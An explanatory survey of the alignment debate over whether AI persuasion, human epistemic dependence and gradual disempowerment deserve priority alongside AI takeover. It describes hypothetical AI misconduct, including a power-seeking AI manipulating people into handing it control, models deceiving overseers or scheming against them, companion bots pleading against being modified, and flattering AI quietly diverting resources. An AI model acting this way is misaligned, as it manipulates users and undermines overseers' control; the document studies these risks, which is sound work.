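# AI persuasion and human epistemic dependence as priorities in alignment research

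## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend. Much of the field grew out of the fear that a future system, more capable than its overseers, would pursue aims nobody gave it and resist correction. Researchers who prioritize this danger look for signs of deception in models, develop ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and design safeguards that would work even if a model were untrustworthy.

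Other researchers think the field has neglected a danger of similar size. People already ask AI systems for news, advice and company. The systems may become very good at changing minds, and people may rely on them for so long that they can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. A society could then lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The two groups disagree mainly about how to rank the problems. Takeover-focused researchers, who rank AI takeover as the top danger, mostly treat bad beliefs and overdependence as real but downstream harms that institutions should handle or that well-aligned AI would help people fix. Disempowerment-focused researchers count the state of human beliefs and judgement among the central problems of alignment. Because alignment has few researchers and limited money, the ranking determines which work gets done.

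### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems seize control from humans by pursuing power against their developers' and users' wishes | None has happened. A small-scale likeness is a bookkeeper who hides transfers until the owner no longer controls the accounts |
| Gradual disempowerment | Humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated seizure of power | A shop lets software choose the stock, then the prices, then the staff, because its competitors do; after some years nobody there could run it without the software |
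| Persuasion | Changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair means or foul | A chatbot lays out the evidence on smoking and a user decides to quit |
| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for example by deception or by exploiting a weakness | A companion app tells a lonely user that it will suffer if they log off |
| Epistemic dependence | Reliance on AI for beliefs and judgements to the point where a person or society can no longer check or replace what the AI supplies | Someone settles every medical question with a chatbot and no longer knows where else to look |
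| Collective epistemics | How well a society, through its institutions, media and conversation, forms accurate beliefs and corrects mistakes | A newspaper reports that the tap water is unsafe, a laboratory tests it, and the paper prints a correction |
| Intent alignment | An AI's trying to do what the person it works for wants | An assistant asked for the cheapest flight looks for the cheapest flight, and ignores the one that pays its maker a commission |

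Takeover and gradual disempowerment can end in the same place, with humans unable to influence what happens to them. They differ in how the world gets there. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no sudden jump in AI ability and no coordinated betrayal, only machines that become the more competitive choice in one human role after another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, treats them as a new class of scenario, separate from the rapid seizures of control that earlier writers on existential risk had in mind. (An existential catastrophe is one that kills humanity or permanently destroys its prospects.)

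Epistemic dependence is easy to confuse with overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the usual definition of overreliance, which is accepting an AI's wrong answer or inappropriately delegating a decision to it. A doctor overrelies on an AI, for example, by adopting its mistaken diagnosis without checking it against the symptoms. Dependence can grow even when the AI is always right. A doctor who follows a reliable system for ten years makes no error by following it, but may still have lost the skill to notice when it fails. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also counts emotional dependence on AI as overreliance, so two studies that report on "overreliance" may have measured different things.

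People already know a mild form of the same shift from looking things up. A search engine returns competing sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns one fluent answer. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that a user who treats the chatbot as an oracle hands over both memory and the work of deciding whom to believe.

Much of the dispute depends on the term "intent alignment". An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants. A flight-booking assistant that misreads a timetable is still intent-aligned, and so is an assistant that helps its owner write a misleading political advert, if that is what the owner wants. Some authors call the case of one AI and one person "single-single alignment".

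### How the debate developed

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, raised the problem in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI trying to help people might give them powers and choices so unfamiliar that they could no longer make meaningful moral judgments. It might also, at their request, produce philosophical arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai also worried that if AI systems had many different owners, each owner would gain by using a system to manipulate everyone else's values.

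In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, shifted attention to persuasion tools such as recommendation feeds and chatbots, which could improve long before AI matched general human ability. In 2021 Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluator METR, explained why companies might build such tools almost by default. A developer can ask people whether an answer convinced them, but needs an expert to say whether it was correct.

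The disempowerment paper of January 2025 widened the subject from individual minds to whole institutions. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at one of the main machine-learning meetings that July. In June 2026, *AI Epistemic Risks*, by Yang, Casper and colleagues, gathered the evidence on how AI affects a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Its 30 authors included AI researchers and psychologists who study misinformation. The debate had relied on thought experiments for most of its history, so the paper marked a change in both method and scale.

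### Who holds which view

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud wrote the disempowerment paper. They argue that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe. Persuasion is only part of their case. They examine the economy, culture and the state in turn, and discuss manipulation and AI companions mainly under culture. A reader could accept their argument about jobs and taxes but doubt the one about beliefs, or the reverse. Dai's case is almost entirely about beliefs and values. Dai has argued that aligning AI to its human users is probably far from enough to make the combination of humans and AI safe.

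Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is the best-known critic of the disempowerment paper. Greenblatt doubts that the failure it describes would happen if developers could align individual systems with their intentions at little extra cost, and worries more about misaligned AI and people who use AI to grab power. But in the same exchanges, Greenblatt grants that extreme persuasion might drive people crazy and that the way developers train AI might lead society to reason badly. Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good.

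Paul Christiano, a founder of the Alignment Research Center and one of the main developers of the idea of intent alignment, replied to Dai in 2018. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that reasoning well about values is hard, harder than manipulating them. He and Dai still disagreed mildly about how important each problem was and how much an extra hour of work would achieve. Christiano supported work on Dai's problem but stayed with intent alignment because he had a strong comparative advantage there. That reason explains his own choice but applies poorly to the field as a whole. Dai made this point at the time, asking who ought to work on the problem if people like Christiano should not.

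Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, guessed in the same discussion that most researchers would agree in private that the problem deserved thought. Shah has since rated persuasion as a far less likely cause of catastrophe than misaligned AI. The company's safety plan gives a second reason for leaving much of the subject aside. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort severe risks by what drives them, and influence over beliefs ends up scattered across their categories:

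- A propagandist who orders disinformation from a model commits *misuse*.
- A model that gives its overseers confident answers while knowing them to be false is a case of *misalignment*. The example is the plan's own.
- A slow decay of public judgement, which no change to one person or one AI system would have prevented, is a *structural risk*.

Shah and colleagues' plan covers misuse and misalignment but leaves structural risks out of scope, without calling them small. It excludes them because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. Shah and colleagues add that technical work still helps, because a regulator can hold models to a fuzzy standard only if developers know how to train models to meet it.

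The views of Barnes, Kokotajlo and Lukas Finnveden, who has written on how to prepare for very capable AI, fall between those of the groups. Barnes judged persuasion a smaller threat than the standard alignment failures, but close enough in size to justify work if good interventions exist. Barnes was also unsure whether to class it as a separate threat or as one instance of the alignment problem. Kokotajlo saw a small chance that persuasion matters more than alignment, but thought it more likely that society's reasoning would gradually worsen. This would still matter a lot, in Kokotajlo's view, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve every other problem, including AI safety. Finnveden starts from the potential benefits, arguing that AI will reshape how a society discovers and spreads facts, so people should steer that change early.

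The camps partly overlap. One of the disempowerment paper's authors told a critic that the topic was interesting in large part because disempowerment makes takeover more likely. Another conceded that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. In 2019, Christiano described how misaligned AI might cause humanity to lose control slowly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who takes the danger of takeover seriously, is one of the epistemic risks paper's 30 authors.

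### One word for several research programmes

Part of the dispute comes from the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start with the grammatical point that calling something aligned requires saying what is aligned and with what. They find three common answers in the machine-learning literature.

*Task reliability* means that a system does what its developers want, such as following instructions or describing an image accurately. A system lacks *social judiciousness* if its outputs, in the setting where it is actually used, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. A very capable future system fails at *takeover avoidance* if it optimises for something people would reject. A recommendation algorithm that maximises clicks and leaves its users addicted or polarised has task reliability but lacks social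 judiciousness.

These ideals reflect different threat models, or accounts of where the harm comes from. Only a capable system could take over. Social harms can come from competence, as when a powerful actor uses a highly persuasive model, or from incompetence, as when a model repeats falsehoods from its training data. The remedies can therefore conflict. A researcher worried about misinformation will want models that make fewer things up, but one worried about takeover may object that the same work makes models more capable, including at scheming against the people who oversee them.

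Jha and colleagues find a similar conflict in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Reducing it might lower the risk of gradual disempowerment, because fewer people would end up isolated in their own beliefs. But a model that can disagree with users needs to judge more accurately what is true, which may also make it more aware of its own situation, and the power to overrule users' convictions might concentrate influence among its developers. Jha and colleagues therefore ask researchers to distinguish the claim that society should avoid gradual disempowerment, which is a policy goal, from the claim that a model should have a particular property, which an experiment can test.

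Jha and colleagues argue from concepts and worked examples, so they don't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. They leave it to future experiments to test whether reducing fabrication measurably improves a model's ability to scheme. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several ideals at once. Their argument does establish that saying "this is not alignment" about a problem doesn't settle its priority. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in work on the dangers of highly advanced systems, and other researchers later used it for other purposes. This history explains why persuasion can look like a side issue to some people in the field, but it isn't evidence of how much harm persuasion will do.

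### The steps in ranking these problems

A person who has to rank these problems, or to judge someone else's ranking, can work through the disagreement in this order:

1. Trace a path from changed beliefs or lost skills to a catastrophe, link by link. Work on harms that have no such path may still be worth doing, but the case for it has to rest on other grounds.
2. Ask whether AI that does what its user wants would break the path. If it would, work on intent alignment already covers most of the problem.
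3. Read the measurements of persuasion and of dependence, and check whether results from experiments hold in everyday use.
4. Find out how many people and how much money the problem already attracts, inside alignment research and outside it.
5. Put numbers, however rough, on the size of the risk and on how much of it further work could remove. Christiano and Dai parted ways here, and two people who agree on every earlier step still can.
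6. Choose a particular piece of work. A high rank for the problem is little use without a project that would reduce it and someone with the skills to carry it out.

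## How influence over beliefs could lead to catastrophe

A false belief leads to catastrophe only if people act on it and their action has enormous, irreversible consequences. There are four main accounts of how this might happen. Each is easier to argue about when written as a list of conditions that must all hold, because the account can be no more likely than its least likely condition, and a sceptic can name the condition they think fails.

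### Path 1: a power-seeking AI persuades people to act for it

1. Developers build an AI system that pursues power against their wishes and can plan over long periods.
2. The system can communicate with people who control something it needs, such as its own safeguards, money, laboratories or weapons.
3. It gets enough of them to act on its behalf, whether by argument, lies, threats or friendship.
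4. Nobody stops the campaign in time, and what those people do gives the system control that humans can't take back.

The people involved needn't know whom they are helping. Kokotajlo pointed out that a caller who pretends to be someone else can often get a password or a favour. Fraudsters have so far automated only a crude version of this, the phishing email. Software that impersonated people as well as a skilled human does could call millions of people.

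Catastrophe could also develop more slowly, without AI impersonating anyone. A commenter on Barnes's essay about persuasion imagined a world in which AI makes most of the media, produces most of the knowledge and effectively raises children. If the AI then became far more capable than any human, it could steer society without anyone noticing until it was too late.

The first condition matters most, because nothing else on the list starts unless a system seeks power. A system that does could use hacking or theft as well as persuasion. Barnes therefore thought that once AI can out-plan humans, researchers should worry mainly about its pursuit of power and treat manipulation as one of its tools.

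But Barnes also saw why persuasive AI might arrive some years before AI that can plan a takeover. A company can train a model on conversations that last minutes or hours, and ask the listeners a few days later what they think. It can also give the model plenty of examples of skilled human persuaders to imitate. Training a model to carry out a plan over months or years is much harder. In the years between, the danger would come from the people who own the persuasive system.

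### Path 2: a government, company or movement entrenches itself

1. One group gets much better persuasive AI than its rivals, or gains control of the AI systems that people already consult.
2. Those systems change beliefs that people act on, and not only opinions that they profess.
3. Rivals and defences fail to catch up.
4. The new beliefs pass from one generation to the next with little loss, and the society that holds them can no longer correct a disastrous course.

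Kokotajlo compares human populations to territory that ideologies fight over, using propaganda to gain ground and censorship to hold it. If AI makes both much cheaper or more effective for some ideologies, those ideologies will expand into their rivals' territory and areas where nobody had strong views. Their followers will also become more dogmatic.

None of this requires superhuman persuasive ability. In Kokotajlo's example, AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and makes propaganda twice as effective as it was in 2020. These numbers are only illustrative, and Kokotajlo asked for research on how the real costs have changed over time. Campaigns already test which messages work on which groups, and feeds already determine what people read. A less familiar tool is the "coach", which reads a conversation and tells its user how to win the other person over.

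Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to spread unevenly, because large movements have more money and data, and the tools improve with use. This could shift the balance between movements, which might stay the same if they all had equally good tools. Central control of the message would also prevent schisms. The likely result is fewer and stronger ideologies.

Kokotajlo thinks it possible but unlikely that better arguments on every side would help the truth to win, since two decades of mass internet use don't seem to have had that effect. A reader objected that writing and radio had become more truthful as more people gained access to them. Kokotajlo agreed that science, business and even sports betting reward accuracy over time, but saw no such tendency in religion or politics. Both were relying on impressions of history rather than measurements.

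Barnes describes how a strong ideology could become permanent. Ideologies already succeed partly by spreading aggressively and holding on to their members. But children still drop their parents' beliefs, converts garble the message, and ideas that clash with reality lose some of their appeal. Highly persuasive AI could prevent much of this, so the ideologies that pushed hardest would win more reliably, whether or not they were true. People who feared manipulation by somebody else's AI would then have good reason to let their children hear only their own side's AI.

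Barnes saw two possible end points: a stable authoritarian state, or a world of isolated groups that can't cooperate or think together about what is right. In either case, people would make poor decisions about technologies capable of killing everyone.

Barnes doubted that a short chat with a stranger's bot would give anyone such influence over people's beliefs, because evolution should have made people hard to manipulate by parties they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners change minds because they have years to do it, and AI systems aren't short of time the way people are. Barnes described an AI companion that, after some months, influences its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that someone else chooses its opinions.

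An assistant could gain the same hold without an emotional bond. It is right about the things its user can check, so the user comes to trust it on things they can't check and lets it summarise the news. Because the user already depends on it, the assistant would need much less persuasion to influence their beliefs.

Some early evidence bears on whether powerful groups would try to use AI to influence beliefs. Barnes cites two Chinese chatbots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, which their operators withdrew and altered in 2017 to stop them from criticising the Communist Party. But silencing a chatbot is much easier than using one to convert people. Barnes also imagined companies fighting regulation through companion bots that tell their users they are afraid of being modified. A reader tested this idea by asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, about such a law five times. It supported the law twice,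 opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. Five runs of an old model are weak evidence, but the reader took them as mild support for a suspicion that chatbots would start pleading for themselves without any company's prompting once such ideas had entered public debate.

Barnes acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. People have often warned that public reasoning is declining and have mostly been wrong, so a new warning needs better evidence than usual. Many absurd beliefs also signal group membership. A believer may repeat a conspiracy theory to show loyalty and never act on it, so AI might change such beliefs easily but with few consequences.

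### Path 3: the cultural path of gradual disempowerment

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including making and spreading culture.
2. Companies, states and individuals replace people with AI, because those who refuse fall behind.
3. The replaced people lose influence, because institutions had served them largely out of need.
4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another faster than people can organise a remedy.
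5. The process goes so far that humans can no longer command resources or reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people, however imperfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A less visible reason is that none of these systems can run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human labour and thought.

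Companies try to please people because people have money, which they have mainly because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

States need people as well, to pay taxes, work in government and fight. Competition with other states gave governments a reason to educate their workers and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as the closest existing example of what AI might do everywhere.

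The argument about culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats beliefs, customs and stories as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them. A community with good recipes or a fair way to settle disputes prospers, and its neighbours copy it. Other variants spread like parasites, by exploiting a psychological weakness. But both kinds needed living people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. This limit still allowed genocide, but it ruled out ideas that nobody could survive holding.

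#### How AI comes to make and select culture

The printing press and the camera changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it and pass it on. AI could take over both roles.

People would have good reasons to let AI influence them. A companion bot offers patience and affection that few humans can match, and AI can cheaply tailor a song or a story to one listener. Once colleagues and friends use AI to create and communicate, anyone who doesn't is at a disadvantage, much like someone who goes to court without a lawyer.

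As AI systems write, summarise and recommend more of what people see, they begin to influence which ideas spread. Ideas that AI can easily understand and reproduce gain an advantage. Human creators adapt their work to suit AI, just as video makers already cater to recommendation algorithms. AI output then ends up in the training data of later models, and the cycle repeats.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of other models. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that a cultural pattern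 can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily, but not that such patterns will crowd out human ones.

Speed is a separate danger. Even if AI systems aimed only at what humans enjoy, they could try far more variants than human authors and find the most addictive or divisive ones sooner. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they would have less time to build resistance to what AI systems find.

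The milder outcome might look like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, while their communities remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, AI systems can sustain an ideology without human believers, so the need for believers no longer limits how much it can hurt people.

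#### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people use the parts of society they still control to rescue the rest, they tend to move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

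Voters could ask the government to protect culture by regulating AI content, but that would give the government power over what they see and read. Giving them more control over the government may not be safer if AI content shapes what voters want.

Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

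All of this could happen without anyone planning it. People may notice the change, but economic growth could hide it, and anyone who holds back alone is at a disadvantage.

Dependence on AI makes resistance even harder. Politicians may ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. If the resulting laws are too complex for humans to review unaided, they will need AI for that too. People can protest or revolt as a last resort, but a state with automated surveillance and security forces could prevent that.

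### Objections to the cultural path, and the replies

Davidson accepts that an old safeguard will disappear once culture no longer depends on productive humans, and finds that worrying. But Davidson argues that AI would dominate only the supply of culture. People who kept their wealth would still decide what to pay for, and there would be little demand for an anti-human creed because humans have strong instincts against dying. Davidson also expects that people exploited by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others, including later generations, will copy those who are flourishing. Davidson presents these arguments as reasons for doubt, not proof.

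Kulveit replied that the argument treats people's tastes as fixed, although culture largely forms them. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore influences demand as well as supply. Kulveit also argued that wealth does little to protect people from this influence, giving the example of people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power who run anonymous accounts that influence American right-wing debate, and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that make culture, and that bad ideas have generally reduced Musk's influence, as the theory of copying predicts. A commenter who sided with Kulveit asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait for money.

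Davidson's point about copying seems strongest for harms like addiction, which visibly damage particular people, but it is weaker for a belief that harms everyone at once. Another of the paper's authors worried most about the spread of the idea that humans should hand power to AI as fast as possible. If a whole society adopted that idea, there might be no healthier group left to copy.

The argument about demand also assumes that people keep their wealth. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told the podcast host Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. A reader on the online forum LessWrong objected that kings gave up power only after revolutions and beheadings, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

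The same reader conceded that ideas had helped, since the French court read Voltaire despite his hostility to it. But Voltaire had few rivals as witty as he was. With AI, a small group could afford to produce content about as engaging as anyone else's, and if people preferred the pro-human version, it would win.

Another doubt is whether the law would keep protecting people's property. *Dos Capital* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that property rights have not historically survived changes this large. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of AI takeover, compares relying on them to waving a crayoned ownership claim at the sea. His remark is about superintelligent systems that ignore human law, so it supports fears of takeover more than the gradual story. Kulveit's argument that people who live on investments depend on the state to enforce their claims fits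 the gradual story better. Davidson replied that they already do. But a worker who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, which would no longer be possible in the gradual story.

#### The missing story

A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper accepted that power might become concentrated, but couldn't see how every human would lose it. A co-author replied that investors may already have little sense of what their companies are doing, that many chief executives don't seem to either, and that much of the economic harm would come from competition. A chief executive who notices that the company is doing harm and stops it still can't keep rivals from doing the same.

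The commenter was unconvinced, because companies still pay their shareholders no matter how little the shareholders understand. They asked for one simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI in charge rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. They also asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why, if people were starving, a politician wouldn't win an election by promising to stop the waste.

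Another defender of the argument offered an analogy in which monkeys rely on humans to look after their interests. Humans who serve the monkeys earn less than those who pursue their own interests, and gradually lose influence. Other humans bid up the price of forest land until even monkeys with investments have to sell, and the rent then ruins them. The analogy at least explains how owners could lose their property.

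Davidson, although a critic, wrote the most detailed scenario. In it, some 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones sell AI that flatters its users and quietly diverts resources to its own goals, without plotting to seize power. People treat warnings as insults and adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree to stop, and no country will let a rival inspect its AI closely enough for the rival to trust it. Over time, people hand nearly all influence to AI systems that produce almost nothing people value.

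Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely. The AI in the story is also partly misaligned, so the story doesn't show whether the same thing could happen with AI that does what its users want. The story therefore partly answers the commenter's challenge. It is coherent, but it depends on a great many people making the same mistake for a long time.

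#### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios treat technology as shaping history while society passively follows. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse and assume nobody organises to stop them. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

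Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has stronger social protection than the United States and the Chinese state can control AI deployment more tightly. Emotional attachment to AI could divide people within countries too. Some users will defend their AI companions, while others will resent what feels like a threat to their freedom. The result could be open conflict between "AI loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" rather than a smooth decline.

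This criticism is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about social movements, and they deal with revolt mainly by supposing that an automated security apparatus would suppress it. But they do consider corrective forces such as redistribution, regulation and more democracy, and give reasons why each might backfire. They also address differences between countries, arguing that if some hold back and others don't, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say.

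The historical cases also support both sides. Jedlička notes that machine-breaking had mostly short-lived effects. Jedlička also allows that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt, and that societies that corrected themselves in the past might fail to do so against a more intelligent AI. The critique makes a smooth and uniform decline less plausible, but doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

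### Path 4: worse collective epistemics make other dangers harder to handle

1. AI makes a society worse at forming accurate beliefs and correcting mistakes, and defences don't make up for it.
2. A separate danger arises in the same period, such as a misaligned AI, an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers.
3. The society fails to respond in time, although a better-informed one would have coped.
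4. The failure is too large to recover from.

This account requires the least technological capability, because it needs only the gradual decline that Kokotajlo expected even if defences improved along with the tools. Such a decline would also make religious and political conflict more likely, adding to the dangers that society has to handle.

Kokotajlo also argued that the date that matters for preventing a takeover is the last day on which it can still be prevented, which may be well before the takeover itself. A society that reasons worse takes longer to recognise a problem and so needs more warning, which leaves less time for safety work. A decline limited to AI safety researchers or the officials they advise could do nearly as much harm as a wider one.

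Influence over beliefs could lead to catastrophe even if nobody believes a lie. The LessWrong user Benquo asked what people would do if taking arguments at face value were a security risk. They might dismiss clever arguments altogether and judge speakers by signs of which group they belong to. If a laboratory then published sound evidence that its newest model deceives its overseers, readers who had learned to distrust persuasive text might ignore the evidence along with the propaganda.

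The hardest condition to establish is that better reasoning would have prevented the catastrophe. Societies with a free press and good science still respond slowly to well-documented threats. Kokotajlo's belief that public reasoning had already worsened during the 2010s was a personal judgement. The importance of this path also depends on how large the other dangers are, because poor reasoning does the most damage when it keeps societies from averting them. Someone who thinks those dangers are small has little reason to rank poor reasoning highly as a cause of catastrophe.

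### Which paths each group accepts

Researchers who focus on disempowerment treat the cultural path as central, along with the economic and political losses that contribute to it. They see entrenchment and declining public judgement as parts of the same process, because people have less influence over a government that uses AI to shape their opinions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes furthest, describing gradual disempowerment as the default outcome of increasingly capable AI, even if developers succeed in aligning it to its users. It says humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards, but acknowledges that a faster disaster could come first.

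Researchers who focus on AI takeover mostly accept that persuasive AI could help someone entrench their power, but they class this as misuse or as a human power grab. Davidson likewise reads much of the disempowerment paper as an account of how most citizens could lose power to the people who own the capital and run the state. Most of these researchers would agree that a society that reasons badly handles every danger worse. They doubt the cultural path most, especially the claim that all humans would lose control even if AI systems did what their users wanted.

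Both groups accept that a power-seeking AI might manipulate people. Takeover-focused researchers count this as part of the takeover problem because the catastrophe starts with the AI's goal. If developers can remove that goal, or contain a system that has it, the AI's skill at persuasion no longer leads to a takeover. Teaching people to resist manipulation would block one method, but the system could still try hacking or theft. Including this path when ranking persuasion as a separate problem would therefore count the same risk twice.

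## Whether AI that does what its user wants would remove the problem

If developers learned to build AI that reliably tries to do what its user wants, at little extra cost, could people still lose control of their future even with that AI helping them throughout? The two groups disagree most sharply on this question. Part of the disagreement goes back to a definition Christiano wrote in 2018.

### Motivation and competence

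In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano defined intent alignment by the AI's motives alone, and he kept that definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). Under this definition, an AI that knew its user better would be a better assistant but no more aligned.

Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can still make moral and psychological mistakes, or build an unaligned AI by accident. He left such mistakes out of the definition because he thought they were much less urgent and expected them to need different techniques.

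Shah described this as a split between motivation and competence. Protecting a user's values from manipulation is mostly a matter of competence. Even an assistant that sincerely tries to shield its user from a propagandist's AI may fail because the other system is cleverer, or because the assistant can't tell a manipulative argument from a good one.

Dai found the split useful but objected to the priorities attached to it. If "alignment" names the urgent problem, anything outside it looks secondary. Dai thought that helping people understand their own values and defending those values against other AIs were also crucial and urgent, though Christiano's definition excluded both. Even using the word in that sense felt to Dai like accepting Christiano's priorities.

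Dai preferred the broader usage of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group that used "alignment" to cover whatever it takes for advanced AI to have good results in the real world. Christiano objected that this would include many problems that would exist without AI. Dai suggested including a problem only if AI makes it much worse or the design of AI could help solve it.

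Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that researchers shouldn't use a definition to settle priorities by implication, and that he regretted his remark about urgency. He didn't think it was obvious that alignment mattered more than the problems Dai raised. He put alignment first because of a rough estimate of what work on each would achieve, and new evidence could change that estimate. Citing his definition as a reason to rank manipulation second therefore goes further than he did.

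### Dai's two problems

The first problem is that aligned AI might corrupt its user's values by accident. Image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that the classifier gets them badly wrong. Dai suspected that human judgement has similar weak spots, and that an AI could find them unintentionally. Suppose an assistant generates thousands of plans for its user's life and keeps the ones the user likes best. Some may be good plans, but others may appeal to the user because they exploit a flaw in how the user judges plans, and the assistant will find more of these as it tries more plans.

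A reader asked why an aligned AI wouldn't foresee this problem, arguing that if its user objects to having their values corrupted, the AI should share the objection and try hard to avoid corrupting them. Dai answered that many people don't worry about this, and that under some approaches to alignment their AI would be only as careful as they are. Even a careful AI would face choices that it couldn't make without consulting its user, and doing so might change the user's mind in the wrong way. If the AI was too cautious, it would get little done, but if it wasn't cautious enough, it would corrupt the user's values despite its efforts.

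Shah thought the analogy with classifiers was weaker than it looked. People's quick intuitions may fail badly in unfamiliar situations, but people can also reason step by step and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. Such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can err in the same direction. Dai gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such errors, and expected this check to work less well against a more powerful persuader.

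Dai's second problem is defending people's values against AI that works for someone else. It is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them, because anyone can check whether the victim has adopted a belief or started acting in the attacker's favour, but nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information. Users could protect themselves by cutting off all outside messages, including those from friends who might be repeating an AI's words, but they would also stop learning.

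People who are sure what is right have an advantage in this contest. Someone who wants only to promote the glory of their god can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind, but someone who is unsure what is right and wants to keep thinking about it can't.

Shah was more worried about this second problem than the first, because a defending AI would probably have to be very competent and wouldn't have long to become so. But Shah thought the problem was less urgent because it lay further in the future. On the first problem, Shah expected a well-motivated AI to realise easily that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible actions in the meantime. Dai replied that realising this is much easier than doing it, because whether an action is irreversible in any way that matters depends on the values the AI is still trying to learn. Dai also wanted people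 to start work immediately, if only to find out whether the problems are so hard that the world should delay advanced AI.

Christiano listed these problems among the things he might work on if alignment came to seem unappealing. He saw them as part of an older difficulty, that a society's values change over time in ways its members wouldn't endorse. He thought society could work out the best way to reason about values later, but that helping people avoid mistakes until then might be more urgent. He also said AI might bring about a catastrophic change in values sooner without speeding up the work to prevent it.

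### Greenblatt's argument from good advice

The disempowerment paper reopened the question in 2025, and Greenblatt answered it with an argument that has roughly these steps:

1. Developers can align an AI with a particular person at little extra cost, and the AI is wise enough to give good advice.
2. People who run companies and governments ask such AI what would happen under different ways of organising them.
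3. If the AI predicts that humans would lose all control, those people choose something else, because they would lose their own power too.
4. They still have the authority to make the change. Shareholders can replace a board, and voters can replace a government.
5. If some organisations go wrong anyway, the rest of the world notices and uses the courts or other means to contain them.

Greenblatt expects selfish shareholders and officials to protect their own positions, so none of this depends on generosity. He also finds it hard to believe that very powerful people wouldn't ask for advice before the organisations they run had deluded them.

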